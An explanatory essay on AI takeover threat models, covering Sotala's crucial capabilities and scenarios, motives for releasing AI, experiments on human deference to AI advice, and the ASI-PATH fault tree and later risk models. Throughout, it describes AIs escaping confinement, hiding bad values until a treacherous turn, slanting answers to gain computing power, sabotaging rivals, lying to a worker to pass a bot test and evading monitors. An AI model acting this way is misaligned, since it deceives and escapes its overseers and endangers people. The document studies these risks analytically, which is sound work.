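A *crucial capability* is a single skill that could make an AI catastrophically dangerous even if it was unremarkable at most other things. Sotala discussed biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and expected there were others. In the usual argument, superintelligence matters only because it is supposed to include whatever skills a takeover requires, so an AI with only those skills would be just as dangerous.

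In an example from the 2016 post on decisive advantage, an AI becomes better at biological attack than the world is at biological defense, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases deadly plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned human facilities. It may then not matter how far intelligence can rise above the human level, because a small lead in one field could be enough.

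Sotala argued that mass killing doesn't require superhuman ability. The Soviet Union could produce about 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year. In 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health services. Another cyberattack cut off power to about half the homes in a Ukrainian region of some 1.3 million people. On manipulation, the chapter cites a study in which a computer model judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" more accurately than their friends did. It also mentions reports that the marketing firm Cambridge Analytica had swayed elections, but notes that these were disputed. The smallpox program is the strongest of these examples, since neither cyberattack came close to killing ten million people.

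### Autonomy and the number of AIs

To cause a catastrophe, an AI with dangerous abilities would also need a way to act in the world. It might escape by persuading someone to help it or by finding a flaw in its confinement. People might also release it on purpose, for reasons ranging from profit to desperation, or follow its advice so faithfully that confining it would make no difference.

Sotala (2016), in *AI risk model*, expected few such AIs if the key idea was hard to discover, if only rich organizations could afford the hardware, or if governments limited who could build one. A long takeoff with open competition would produce many. Successfully confining the first AI can also increase the number, since it gives other projects time to build their own. Copies with the same goals count as one AI in this scheme, even if there are millions of them.

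### Four scenarios and 648 combinations

Sotala illustrated the scheme with four scenarios.

| Scenario | Advantage | Threshold | Source of capability | Autonomy | AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | High | Intelligence explosion | Escape | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | High | Gradual shift in power | Release for economic reasons | Several |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Low | Crucial capabilities | Escape | Several |
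| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | High | Crucial capabilities | Control despite confinement | One |

In the classic takeover, a self-improving AI escapes to the internet and secretly gathers resources before it strikes. In the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AIs because they do the work well, until the AIs make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but they have come to depend on the systems.

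The desperate AIs are prototypes that suspect another prototype is more capable. They attack despite poor odds because they expect worse odds later, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In the last scenario, Google follows the advice of a strategic AI and becomes too powerful for society to stop. The AI writes code that people find hard to understand, and this code quietly sabotages competing projects until Google dominates the world.

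Sotala didn't count the possible combinations. If the threshold has two values, low and high, the table of dimensions allows 2 × 2 × 9 × 9 × 2, or 648. Many of these make little sense. The chapter presents collective takeoff and the three forms of hard takeoff only as routes to decisive advantage, which excludes the 144 combinations that pair them with a major advantage. Excluding another 18 in which a single AI has a collective takeoff, and 16 in which an AI escapes from people who have been handing it power, leaves 470. In 72 of those, the source of capability is "something else", with no mechanism specified.

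The remaining combinations also share most of their steps. An AI needs both a source of capability and a way of gaining autonomy, so the scheme is partly conjunctive. Closing all nine ways of gaining autonomy would block every combination, however many sources of capability remained. Social manipulation appears on both lists, so several routes would be weaker if people learned to resist it. Every combination in which an AI deliberately acts against people also depends on the value claim, which the chapter leaves aside. Whether so many combinations make the total risk high is a separate question.

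A combination also doesn't describe in detail how a disaster would unfold. As late as 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* criticized the lack of concrete, step-by-step descriptions of how AI could get from its current abilities to a catastrophe.

### Danger without superintelligence

Every dimension includes at least one option that doesn't require superintelligence, and the "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario combines several of these options. Sotala used this point to answer critics who argue that intelligence is not a single quantity and that we therefore needn't worry about an AI becoming superior in every respect. Sotala replied that an AI needs to be superior only in the respects that matter for causing harm.

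The obvious reply is that defenses improve too. Sotala acknowledged that the skill in biological attack an AI would need to threaten the world depends on the strength of the world's biological defenses. People would also have AI of their own. *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, who found it extremely implausible that humanity would face high-level AI before well-funded groups had AI that could be strategically decisive in their hands. If the defenders' tools keep pace, an AI may never gain a small lead in one skill.

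Sotala's answer relies on the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argued that attackers adopt new technology sooner than defenders, and that a defender must stop every attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once. But in a passage Sotala quotes, Schneier also writes that "society still wins" mostly, because attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy it. The attacks on computers and power grids succeeded, and society recovered. One success is enough only if a single attack can kill millions, which is much easier to imagine with an engineered pandemic than with a computer worm.

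It is harder to argue that an AI without superintelligence could take over the world than that it could kill large numbers of people. The AI in the plague example would need skill in logistics and production as well as biology, and it would have to keep itself running after the human economy collapsed. Each requirement makes it look less like a narrow system with one dangerous skill. However, Kosoy noted that people are automating more and more infrastructure, which would make it easier for an AI to survive without them and give it more systems to attack.

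## Why people might hand autonomy and power to AI voluntarily

A common proposal for dangerous AI was to confine it, or "box" it, by limiting what it could do and whom it could contact. Many writers then asked whether a very intelligent AI could escape. Sotala pointed out that even perfect confinement works only if the people in charge want to keep the AI confined. A careful group's escape-proof box may do little good once another group builds an AI and deliberately sets it free.

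The argument depends on three premises: someone has a reason to give an AI autonomy, that person is able to do so, and one such person is enough. The second is the easiest to accept, because whoever runs an AI can usually let it act without approval. Sotala argued in a 2018 chapter that US law already allows an AI to run a company, because a person can register a limited liability company, sign an agreement that the company will do whatever the AI decides, and then withdraw.

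The claim that one person is enough is weaker. If many groups decide independently, a small chance that each will release its AI becomes a large chance that at least one will, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with dealing cards until the ace of clubs appears. But a release leads to catastrophe only if the freed AI can do great harm, acts in a way that causes it, and no one can stop it. Groups with obedient AIs of similar ability might contain it. The groups' decisions are also unlikely to be independent, since competitors in one market face the same pressures.

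### Reasons for releasing an AI

Profit is the reason Sotala developed most fully. A company run by an AI could decide faster, take in more information and avoid office politics. A company that kept humans in charge might go out of business if its competitors did well by putting AIs in charge. This pressure would drive the gradual shift in power that Sotala described, in which there might never be a single moment when anyone decided to release a general AI.

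Financial firms already let programs make some trades within fractions of a second, which leaves no time for a person to approve each one. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected these firms to adopt most advances toward general AI quickly, because a program that combines more sources of knowledge should trade better.

Armed forces also want speed. Sotala cites Wallach and Allen (2012), who wrote that the US military wanted the human operators of robot weapons to eventually be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop". A person in the loop must give an order before the robot does anything potentially lethal, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene if something goes wrong. Operators of some missile defense systems already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, though Sotala concedes that these systems were merely automatic, carrying out preprogrammed steps. He adds that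 an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, which gives armies another reason to build drones that need no pilot.

More recently, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) described the US military's use of the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, in its war against Iran. The system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. The commanders still made the decisions, but a faster system puts pressure on them to decide faster.

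Sotala also lists criminal and terrorist motives. These matter here mainly because fear of lawsuits or lost customers might restrain a company but would not restrain a terrorist.

Some people might free an AI out of moral concern. A few philosophers have asked whether machines could have rights, and Sotala suggested that a designer might come to see an AI as something like a child that deserved its freedom, even if the designer knew it could not suffer. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* offers a more self-interested reason. It argues that AIs without legal rights would have no legitimate way to pursue their goals, so they would learn to deceive people and evade control, and that legal freedom would give them less reason to rebel. People might therefore release AIs as a safety measure, an idea that resembles Shulman's proposal to make cooperation more attractive to an AI.

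Others might release an AI because they trust it. They might think it too weak to be dangerous, as researchers in 2016 reasonably did when they connected their systems to the internet unconfined. Or they might believe that it shares human values. Such trust leads to disaster only if it is mistaken. Good behavior during testing is poor evidence that the trust is justified if the AI is waiting for a chance to act against people, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

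The last reason is desperation. James Miller (2012) observed that someone close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might release an AI even if they knew it was dangerous. Suppose a dying person has a 1% chance of survival without the AI and a 5% chance with it, because the AI might find a cure but will probably kill everyone. A person who cares only about surviving should release it. This gamble is terrible for everyone else, who would probably die, but the dying person risks only a 1% chance of survival.

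Competition affects every firm in a market, year after year, whereas desperation leads to release only if an unusual person also controls a powerful AI. The case for voluntary release therefore depends mostly on profit and military advantage.

### Fear of malfunction

Companies have strong reasons to be careful about giving control to AI. An AI that runs a business badly can ruin it, and its owners may be liable for the damage. Sotala accepted that this would limit how much control large, established companies gave to AI. But it also creates an opening for startups, which can try to overtake those companies by taking the risk that they avoid.

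Sotala cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch, as evidence that some firms accept such risks. The possibility of losses on this scale did not stop firms in a profitable business from trusting programs with enormous sums. The case is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, since Knight's program was not a general AI and the loss was financial.

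The reply about startups leaves out that a startup has little to lose partly because it controls little, so an AI in charge of one begins with few resources. The danger comes later, if the startup grows or if larger companies see it succeed and copy it. Liability is also a weak restraint on the worst outcomes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, and an accident that kills ten million people would cost it no more than one that only bankrupts it.

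### An adviser that makes the decisions

An AI might also gain power while formally confined. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions and leaves every decision to people. They argue that people might lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to check its advice.

An early example comes from Friedman and Kahn (1992), who discussed APACHE, a computer system that advised doctors. As doctors came to trust it, they might begin to act on its recommendations automatically, and challenging those recommendations would become harder. Eventually APACHE might in effect determine clinical decisions, although it had no power to treat anyone. Wallach and Allen described robots that locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always shoot where the robot points, their decision to fire is already a formality, and giving the robot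 its own gun would only remove that step.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) noted that officials often follow procedures strictly because using their own judgment would expose them to blame if something went wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that following an AI's recommendations would be an even better way to avoid blame.

Sotala imagined a company whose AI adviser has never been wrong, so no employee wants to risk their job by opposing it. Suppose its first 200 recommendations have all worked, and a manager thinks the next one is a mistake. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple statistical rule for unbroken runs of success, puts the chance that the next recommendation is bad at 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. If the manager objects to 80% of bad recommendations but also to 10% of good ones, an objection raises that chance to only about 4%. A manager who wanted the best result for the company would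 usually defer to the AI, and one who feared blame would have even more reason to.

The result depends heavily on the manager's skill. If the manager objected to only 1% of good recommendations, an objection would raise the chance that a recommendation was bad to about 28%, which would usually justify a closer look. People who stop making such decisions themselves may lose this skill, which would make deferring more reasonable each year.

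The calculation also holds only if the next recommendation is like the previous 200. An AI that gave good advice until it had enough influence would have the same perfect record. Its next recommendation might be to buy more computers, or to close the department that checks its work. It could do this without being hostile. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an AI built to answer questions accurately might slant some answers to obtain more computing power, because that would help it answer later questions better. An AI's plan might also be too complicated for any human to understand, so even a manager willing to object could not tell whether to do so.

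### How often people override AI advice

Estimates of how much people defer to AI vary widely between experiments. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set to answer some problems correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others. Those with access consulted it on about half of the problems. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

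The 79.8% figure overstates the AI's influence, because many participants would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Those who worked alone got only 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to the AI got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Faulty advice therefore reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Shaw and Nave also found that people with access to the AI were more confident in their answers, although about half of its answers were wrong.

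To stop a bad recommendation, a person may need to admit that they don't know whether it is right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. The AI used in the experiments was almost always wrong. In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while people who could consult it declined only 3% of the time. In another, where participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, people without the AI declined 41% of the time and people who could consult it declined 8% of the time.

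Participants with money at stake consulted the AI less often and gave more correct answers. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people in Shaw and Nave's work were also far more likely to override wrong advice when they had incentives for accuracy and immediate feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from an AI and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work.

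People seem to defer less when they have already made up their minds. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 young members of the public in nine countries. Participants answered first, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

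Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. But Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so this figure may include people who agreed with the AI from the start. The comparison between the groups is also imperfect, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Rejecting a machine's advice can also be deadly, as it was in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after dismissing the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified it as civilian.

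People may more often follow AI advice in part than obey or reject it entirely. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each participant then saw either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio recommended by an AI and could revise their original choice. Although 81% made changes, only about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. An AI with this much influence could shift a great deal of money if millions of people consulted it, even though it would not control any one person's pension.

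Trust does not always change behavior. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026) describes an experiment that asked 572 people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize with a charity. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than human advisers, yet average donations did not differ significantly among those who consulted the AI, a human or nobody. This is weak evidence that people resist AI advice, because the AI and the human advisers suggested almost the same amounts. When the researchers asked the AI directly, it gave the full £97 to charity every time, but in conversation it accommodated the participants.

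Professionals might be harder to mislead than volunteers answering trivia questions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of excessive deference, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their real work. In a randomized trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors would do if the chatbot made a serious mistake.

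The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists that is closer to the case of the trusted adviser. The researchers presented suggestions as coming from a new AI product and made the first ten correct to establish its credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly, down from 82.3%. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A perfect record may therefore make people less able to catch a system's first failure.

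None of these experiments tested the fear of blame that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, a wrong answer cost a participant the same amount whether it was the AI's or their own. An official who would lose their job for wrongly overriding the AI, but not for following a mistaken recommendation, has a much stronger reason to obey it.

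## A fault tree for superintelligence catastrophe

Barrett and Baum's fault tree, the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model (ASI-PATH), uses a single box for a developer's decision never to confine an AI. It maps what else would have to happen before that decision led to catastrophe. Unlike Sotala's scheme, it also shows how those events combine logically, so it is a good test of the claim that the danger is disjunctive.

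### Fault trees and influence diagrams

A fault tree starts with an accident, the "top event", and works down through its causes, with a logic gate at each junction. The event above an AND gate can happen only if everything below the gate happens, while any one thing below an OR gate is enough.

Suppose a hospital goes dark if the electricity grid fails AND the backup supply fails, and the backup fails if the generator doesn't start OR its fuel tank is empty. Let the chances be 10% for the grid, 5% for the generator and 2% for the tank. If the three are independent, the backup fails with a probability of 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or 6.9%, and the hospital goes dark with a probability of 0.10 × 0.069, or about 0.7%. The general rules for independent events are:

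AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A fault tree can be useful without numbers because it shows which repairs would prevent the accident on their own. ASI-PATH appeared in this form, with every box either true or false.

An influence diagram adds arrows to show which things make others more or less likely, and some of its boxes stand for decisions. In the hospital example, an arrow would run from "test the generator monthly" to "the generator doesn't start". Barrett and Baum include five decisions, such as setting up review boards for risky projects and confining the AI. Each decision has a separate arrow to every bottom box it affects, because its effect on each may differ. For example, a review board might stop a large project to imitate part of the human brain but miss an AI that emerged from an existing computer network.

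### Six conditions that must all hold

ASI-PATH's top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. It requires a self-improving AI both to gain a decisive strategic advantage and to use it unsafely. Each of these requires three further conditions.

| Half of the tree | Condition |
|---|---|
| The AI gains a decisive advantage | Takeoff to superintelligence is possible |
| | People create a seed AI |
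| | Containment fails |
| The AI acts unsafely | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| | Nothing deters the AI |

Several of these conditions were in dispute. Bringsjord and colleagues had argued in 2012 that people might never build an AI of human intelligence, or that such an AI might be unable to build smarter ones. Others, including Hall, thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI might make its own goals safe. Steve Omohundro disagreed, arguing that even an AI whose only goal was to play good chess could hoard the world's resources to play better. Bostrom argued that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive advantage, which would make the last condition practically certain.

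AND gates join all six conditions. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But a conjunction need not be improbable. If each condition had a 90% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be about 53%. These figures are illustrative, as are those below unless a source is named.

The tree's structure matters more than either figure. In this family of scenarios, catastrophe requires all six conditions at the top of the tree, so preventing any one of them would prevent it. For example, containment that always worked would be enough even if every AI had terrible goals. Sotala's warning that people must close every route applies lower in the tree, where containment itself can fail in several ways.

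### The alternatives lower down

OR gates appear under the second condition, the creation of a seed AI. Barrett and Baum list three types of seed AI: an AI of novel design, an emulation of a whole human brain, and anything else. A novel design could be an AGI, perhaps one that arises from a network of simpler AIs. It could also be a specialist that is worse than people at most things but very good at AI research, a "neuromorphic" AI that copies only part of the brain, or something not yet imagined.

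Brain emulation has its own AND gate, which requires someone to scan a brain in enough detail, translate the scan into a digital model, and run the model. Emulation would need fewer theoretical breakthroughs than a novel design, but failure at any of the three steps would rule it out.

Adding alternatives at this level can raise the total risk by only a limited amount. If each of the three types of seed AI had an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 49%, and more types would push that figure toward 100%. But with the other five conditions at 50% each, the chance of catastrophe would only double, from 1.6% to 3.1%, even if somebody were certain to build a seed AI. A long list of ways to build a dangerous AI is therefore weak evidence about the total risk unless the other conditions are also likely.

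The containment branch is ambiguous about how its two safeguards combine. Takeoff limits stop an AI from improving itself into a superintelligence, while superintelligence containment stops a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage. Barrett and Baum write that "containment fails if takeoff limits fail or if superintelligence containment fails", which describes an OR gate. Their next sentence describes an AND gate, in which the AI gains a decisive advantage if it takes off and the resulting superintelligence is not contained.

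An AND gate makes better sense than an OR gate, because under OR an AI that had taken off but was still securely confined would count as having a decisive advantage. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) also describes containment as working either by limiting self-improvement or by stopping the superintelligence afterwards, so both would have to fail. If each kind of protection fails half the time, containment fails 25% of the time under AND and 75% under OR, so using OR triples the total risk.

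Further down this branch, takeoff limits fail if either a hard or a soft takeoff occurs despite them. Each kind of takeoff can come from the same three hardware and software sources that Sotala used. Superintelligence containment fails if the AI escapes or if the developers never used containment. They might lack the means, think it futile, or want the AI to win.

### Thirty ways to fail at safe goals

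Barrett and Baum found no consensus on how to make an AI's goals safe, so they called this part of the model exploratory. They divided human attempts into three approaches. Some researchers wanted a mathematical proof, before launch, that the AI's goals would stay safe as it improved itself. Others, such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, preferred to shape the AI's goals during takeoff through reward and punishment, somewhat as parents raise a child. This requires a soft takeoff, because a hard one would leave no time to train the AI. The third category covers all other approaches.

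An approach can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the programmers make a mistake in applying it, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff. Three approaches, five kinds of failure and two periods give 30 boxes at the bottom of the tree. Barrett and Baum save space by drawing the repeated parts once, as modules.

The three approaches only make sense joined by AND, because neglecting an approach counts as one way for it to fail. If they were joined by OR, skipping mathematical proofs would guarantee unsafe goals even if training had worked perfectly. So catastrophe requires at least three of the thirty boxes to be true, one under each approach. If each box independently had a 10% chance of being true, each approach, with its ten boxes, would fail about 65% of the time, but all three would fail together only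 about 28% of the time.

Barrett and Baum offer a second version of this branch, which sorts the attempts by what people would do. Developers could build four kinds of measure into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training, and other measures. People could take further measures during takeoff. It was unclear how many of these would have to work, so the diagram has two gates labeled "AND/OR?".

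The four built-in measures could plausibly be joined by either an AND gate or an OR gate. If the AI is open to training, its initial goals may not need to be safe or stable, so one measure might be enough. Goal safety would then fail only if all four measures failed, which is an AND gate. But safe goals are useless if they change during takeoff, so perhaps every measure must work. Goal safety would then fail if any one measure failed, which is an OR gate. If each measure independently fails half the time, goal safety fails about 6% of the time under AND and 94% under OR.

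The upper gate raises the same question about built-in measures and measures during takeoff. If the latter also fail half the time, the two undecided gates allow four answers:

| Gate joining the four built-in measures | Gate joining built-in measures with those during takeoff | Chance that goal safety fails |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 3% |
| AND | OR | 53% |
| OR | AND | 47% |
| OR | OR | 97% |

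Barrett and Baum suggest that a modeler could give each combination of gates a probability. If all four are equally likely, the average is 50%, even though the answer could be 3% or 97%. Better estimates for each measure would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how safety works.

### More than one AI

ASI-PATH models one takeoff at a time, so it leaves out a disjunction above its top event, in which any of several projects could cause a catastrophe. If each of fifty projects independently has the 1.6% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one project does is about 54%.

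But the projects share at least one condition, because superintelligence is possible either for all of them or for none. If that condition has a 50% chance and only the other five vary from project to project, the total falls to about 40%. Baum and colleagues left the case of several superintelligences to future research, but noted that it might be important to avoid catastrophe from all of them. In that case, the conjunctive tree leads to the same problem as Yudkowsky's card deck, because a safeguard that works for one AI has to keep working for every later one.

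### Bostrom against Goertzel

Baum and colleagues used the tree to analyze a dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel, who had criticized Bostrom's 2014 book. They matched three points of disagreement to three of the six conditions.

The first concerns containment, which is easier if people notice an AI's bad values while it is still weak. Bostrom's treacherous turn implies that they may not notice, because the AI will hide its values. Goertzel thought that an AI of middling intelligence could not keep up a "web of lies" in front of smarter humans, and would show its bad values before it learned to conceal them. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble".

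On human attempts to make an AI's goals safe, Bostrom argued that simple goals, such as calculating digits of pi, are easier to program than human values. Goertzel, following Sotala, replied that AIs were getting better at learning complicated things, so human values might be only somewhat harder for them to learn than other concepts. Baum and colleagues added that nearly all humans have acceptable values but almost none could conquer the world, which suggests that good values may be easier to acquire than the ability to do so.

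The last point is whether an AI would improve its own goals. Bostrom expected an AI to protect its goals from change, since a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice, but he conceded that these values might be abstract enough to permit things people would find abhorrent.

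Baum and colleagues then estimated what each position implied, and how much weight it deserved.

| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| Humans fail to make goals safe | 90% | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% | 90.5% |
| Catastrophe (product of the three) | 51% | 10% | | 25% |

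Giving both men equal weight on every point yields 26%. This is close to 25% by coincidence, because Baum and colleagues favored Goertzel on the first two points and Bostrom on the third, and the effects nearly cancel.

Baum and colleagues chose these probabilities themselves rather than taking them from Bostrom and Goertzel. They said they had put little effort into the choice and warned that some of the numbers could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also set the other three conditions to 100% for convenience, although they thought the creation of a seed AI was far from certain. If its probability were 10%, the 25% would fall to 2.5%. Bostrom and Goertzel could also both be wrong, in which case the probability might be almost anything between 0 and 1.

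Baum and colleagues gave the treacherous turn a weight of only 10%, partly because the AIs of 2017 could recognize faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with lies. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) describes an incident in which a language model reportedly told a worker that it was a person with impaired vision, so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. The lie was discovered, which fits the sordid stumble, but AIs' inability to deceive people is now a weaker reason for the low weight.

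The analysis is more useful on confinement. Isolating an AI makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also prevent the AI from learning human values through contact with people. Suppose containment and goal safety each have a 50% chance of failing, for a product of 25%. If confinement cuts the chance of containment failure to 30% but raises the chance of goal safety failure to 90%, the product rises to 27%, so the precaution slightly increases the risk. Bostrom's proposal for an isolated international project concentrated on containment, while Goertzel's for an open one concentrated on goal safety. Baum and colleagues suggested that a confined AI might still learn enough from a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection kept with it.

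### Objections to the tree

Baum agreed with the obvious complaint that nobody has measured any of the probabilities. *AI Researcher Seth Baum* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the project, quotes him as saying, "Computers have never taken over the world and killed everyone before." *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) proposed using expert judgment instead. It recommended asking AI specialists which steps matter and forecasting specialists how long such steps usually take, and recording ranges instead of single figures. The analysis of Bostrom and Goertzel did neither, though it called for formal surveys later.

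Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed estimates of existential risk and found that every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Historical data do not always help much. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk that research on modified influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied to them that better analyses would need large investments and that analysts should design them to support decisions. That defense is reasonable when one option is better under any plausible numbers, but confinement is a harder case because the choice depends on numbers that nobody has.

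Catch-all boxes are another weakness. ASI-PATH has an "other" category for seed AIs, novel designs, AGIs, approaches to goal safety, kinds of failure and built-in measures. Of the 30 bottom boxes on goal safety, 14 fall under at least one "other" category. An expert can estimate how often programmers make mistakes but has little basis for estimating the chance of "something else". Leaving these boxes out would be worse, because it would in effect give every unforeseen possibility a probability of zero. Barrett and Baum called the model "ASI-PATH 1.0" and expected it to change.

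The assumption of independence distorts the numbers more. Beard and colleagues note that fault trees cope poorly with events that depend on one another or share a cause. In ASI-PATH, the speed of takeoff is an important shared cause, because a hard takeoff leaves little time to contain an AI and no time to train it. Suppose hard and soft takeoffs are equally likely, and that containment and goal safety each fail 90% of the time in a hard takeoff and 10% of the time in a soft one, independently within each case. Each then fails half the time overall, so treating them as independent overall gives a 25% chance that both fail. But they tend to fail together, and the true chance is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 41%.

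Barrett and Baum knew of such connections. They wrote that building a seed AI earlier might make takeoff slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to design it safely. Their influence arrows could represent this, but the simple product in the follow-up does not. In a later model, *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, takeoff speed influences whether an AI is aligned with human aims. Beard and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, in which a table attached to each box gives its probability for every combination of states of the boxes that affect it. Any fault tree can be converted into one, but somebody must fill in all the tables, and with little evidence the results depend heavily on the starting guesses.

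Finally, ASI-PATH covers only scenarios involving recursive self-improvement. Barrett and Baum chose these because they had received so much attention, and acknowledged that other kinds of AI might do great harm. Their companion chapter has a simpler tree that adds one alternative, in which people build a superintelligence directly. Neither tree includes an AI that causes a disaster without dominating the world, which Sotala thought much more likely. A low result from ASI-PATH would therefore not show that the total risk from AI is low.

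Baum's 2024 analysis widened the scope to include a gradual takeover by many connected AIs, much like the one in Sotala's scheme. It kept the two halves of the old tree:

Risk = P(AI is able to take over) × P(catastrophe, given that ability)

The first term depends on six abilities: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. Baum did not multiply them together, because they support one another. An AI that is good at manipulation can trick employees into revealing passwords, and one that earns money can pay for research. Baum gave no exact formula for this term, which avoids false precision but leaves no way to calculate the risk from it.

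### Risk models of 2025 and 2026

Recent quantitative models base their numbers on things people can observe. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with the harm that attackers cause without AI and then estimates how much AI adds. For example, if a criminal group attempts 100 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected annual loss is $2 million. If AI lets the group attempt 150 attacks and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss more than doubles, to $4.5 million. ASI-PATH could not include such a comparison because a takeover by a superintelligence has no baseline.

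Experts still supply many of the figures, but in a more disciplined way. Under *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they estimate each quantity at several levels of measured AI ability, with a best guess and a confidence interval. An analyst can then update the model when a new AI scores higher on the relevant test. The cybersecurity study uses two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to represent the state of the art. It compares estimates from panels of human experts with estimates from language models playing the part of experts. Using language models saves a great deal of labor, but they could share blind spots that a human panel would not.

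The study connects its steps in a Bayesian network and samples from it repeatedly, which gives a range of possible losses instead of a single figure like 25%. It also identifies which steps contribute most to the uncertainty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods because they let analysts revise an expert's initial guess after each new test of a model. It also describes copulas, mathematical functions that represent how strongly several risks tend to occur together. Copulas could account for containment and goal safety failing at once, if someone could estimate how strongly the two failures are connected.

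Such methods work best for cybercrime, where attacks and ransoms leave a record. For a sudden loss of control, which has no such record, the diagram in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* puts most safeguards early, such as halting development when AIs approach dangerous levels of automated research.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* instead describes how the competition between AI and its overseers changes over time. In this model, more advanced AIs become better at evading the systems that monitor them, but also better at building such systems. People depend on AI help to keep up. If they fall behind, they can no longer trust that help, so they fall further behind. A fault tree can't naturally represent this feedback, because its causes run only upward to the top event. But the dynamical model introduces new uncertain quantities,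 such as how fast each ability grows.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that there was still no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and that insiders gave personal guesses, which they call "p(doom)". Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tree of threats that a team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp built to break such guesses into parts. Users enter their own probability for each pathway, compare their totals with other people's, and see how much the result changes when they alter an assumption.

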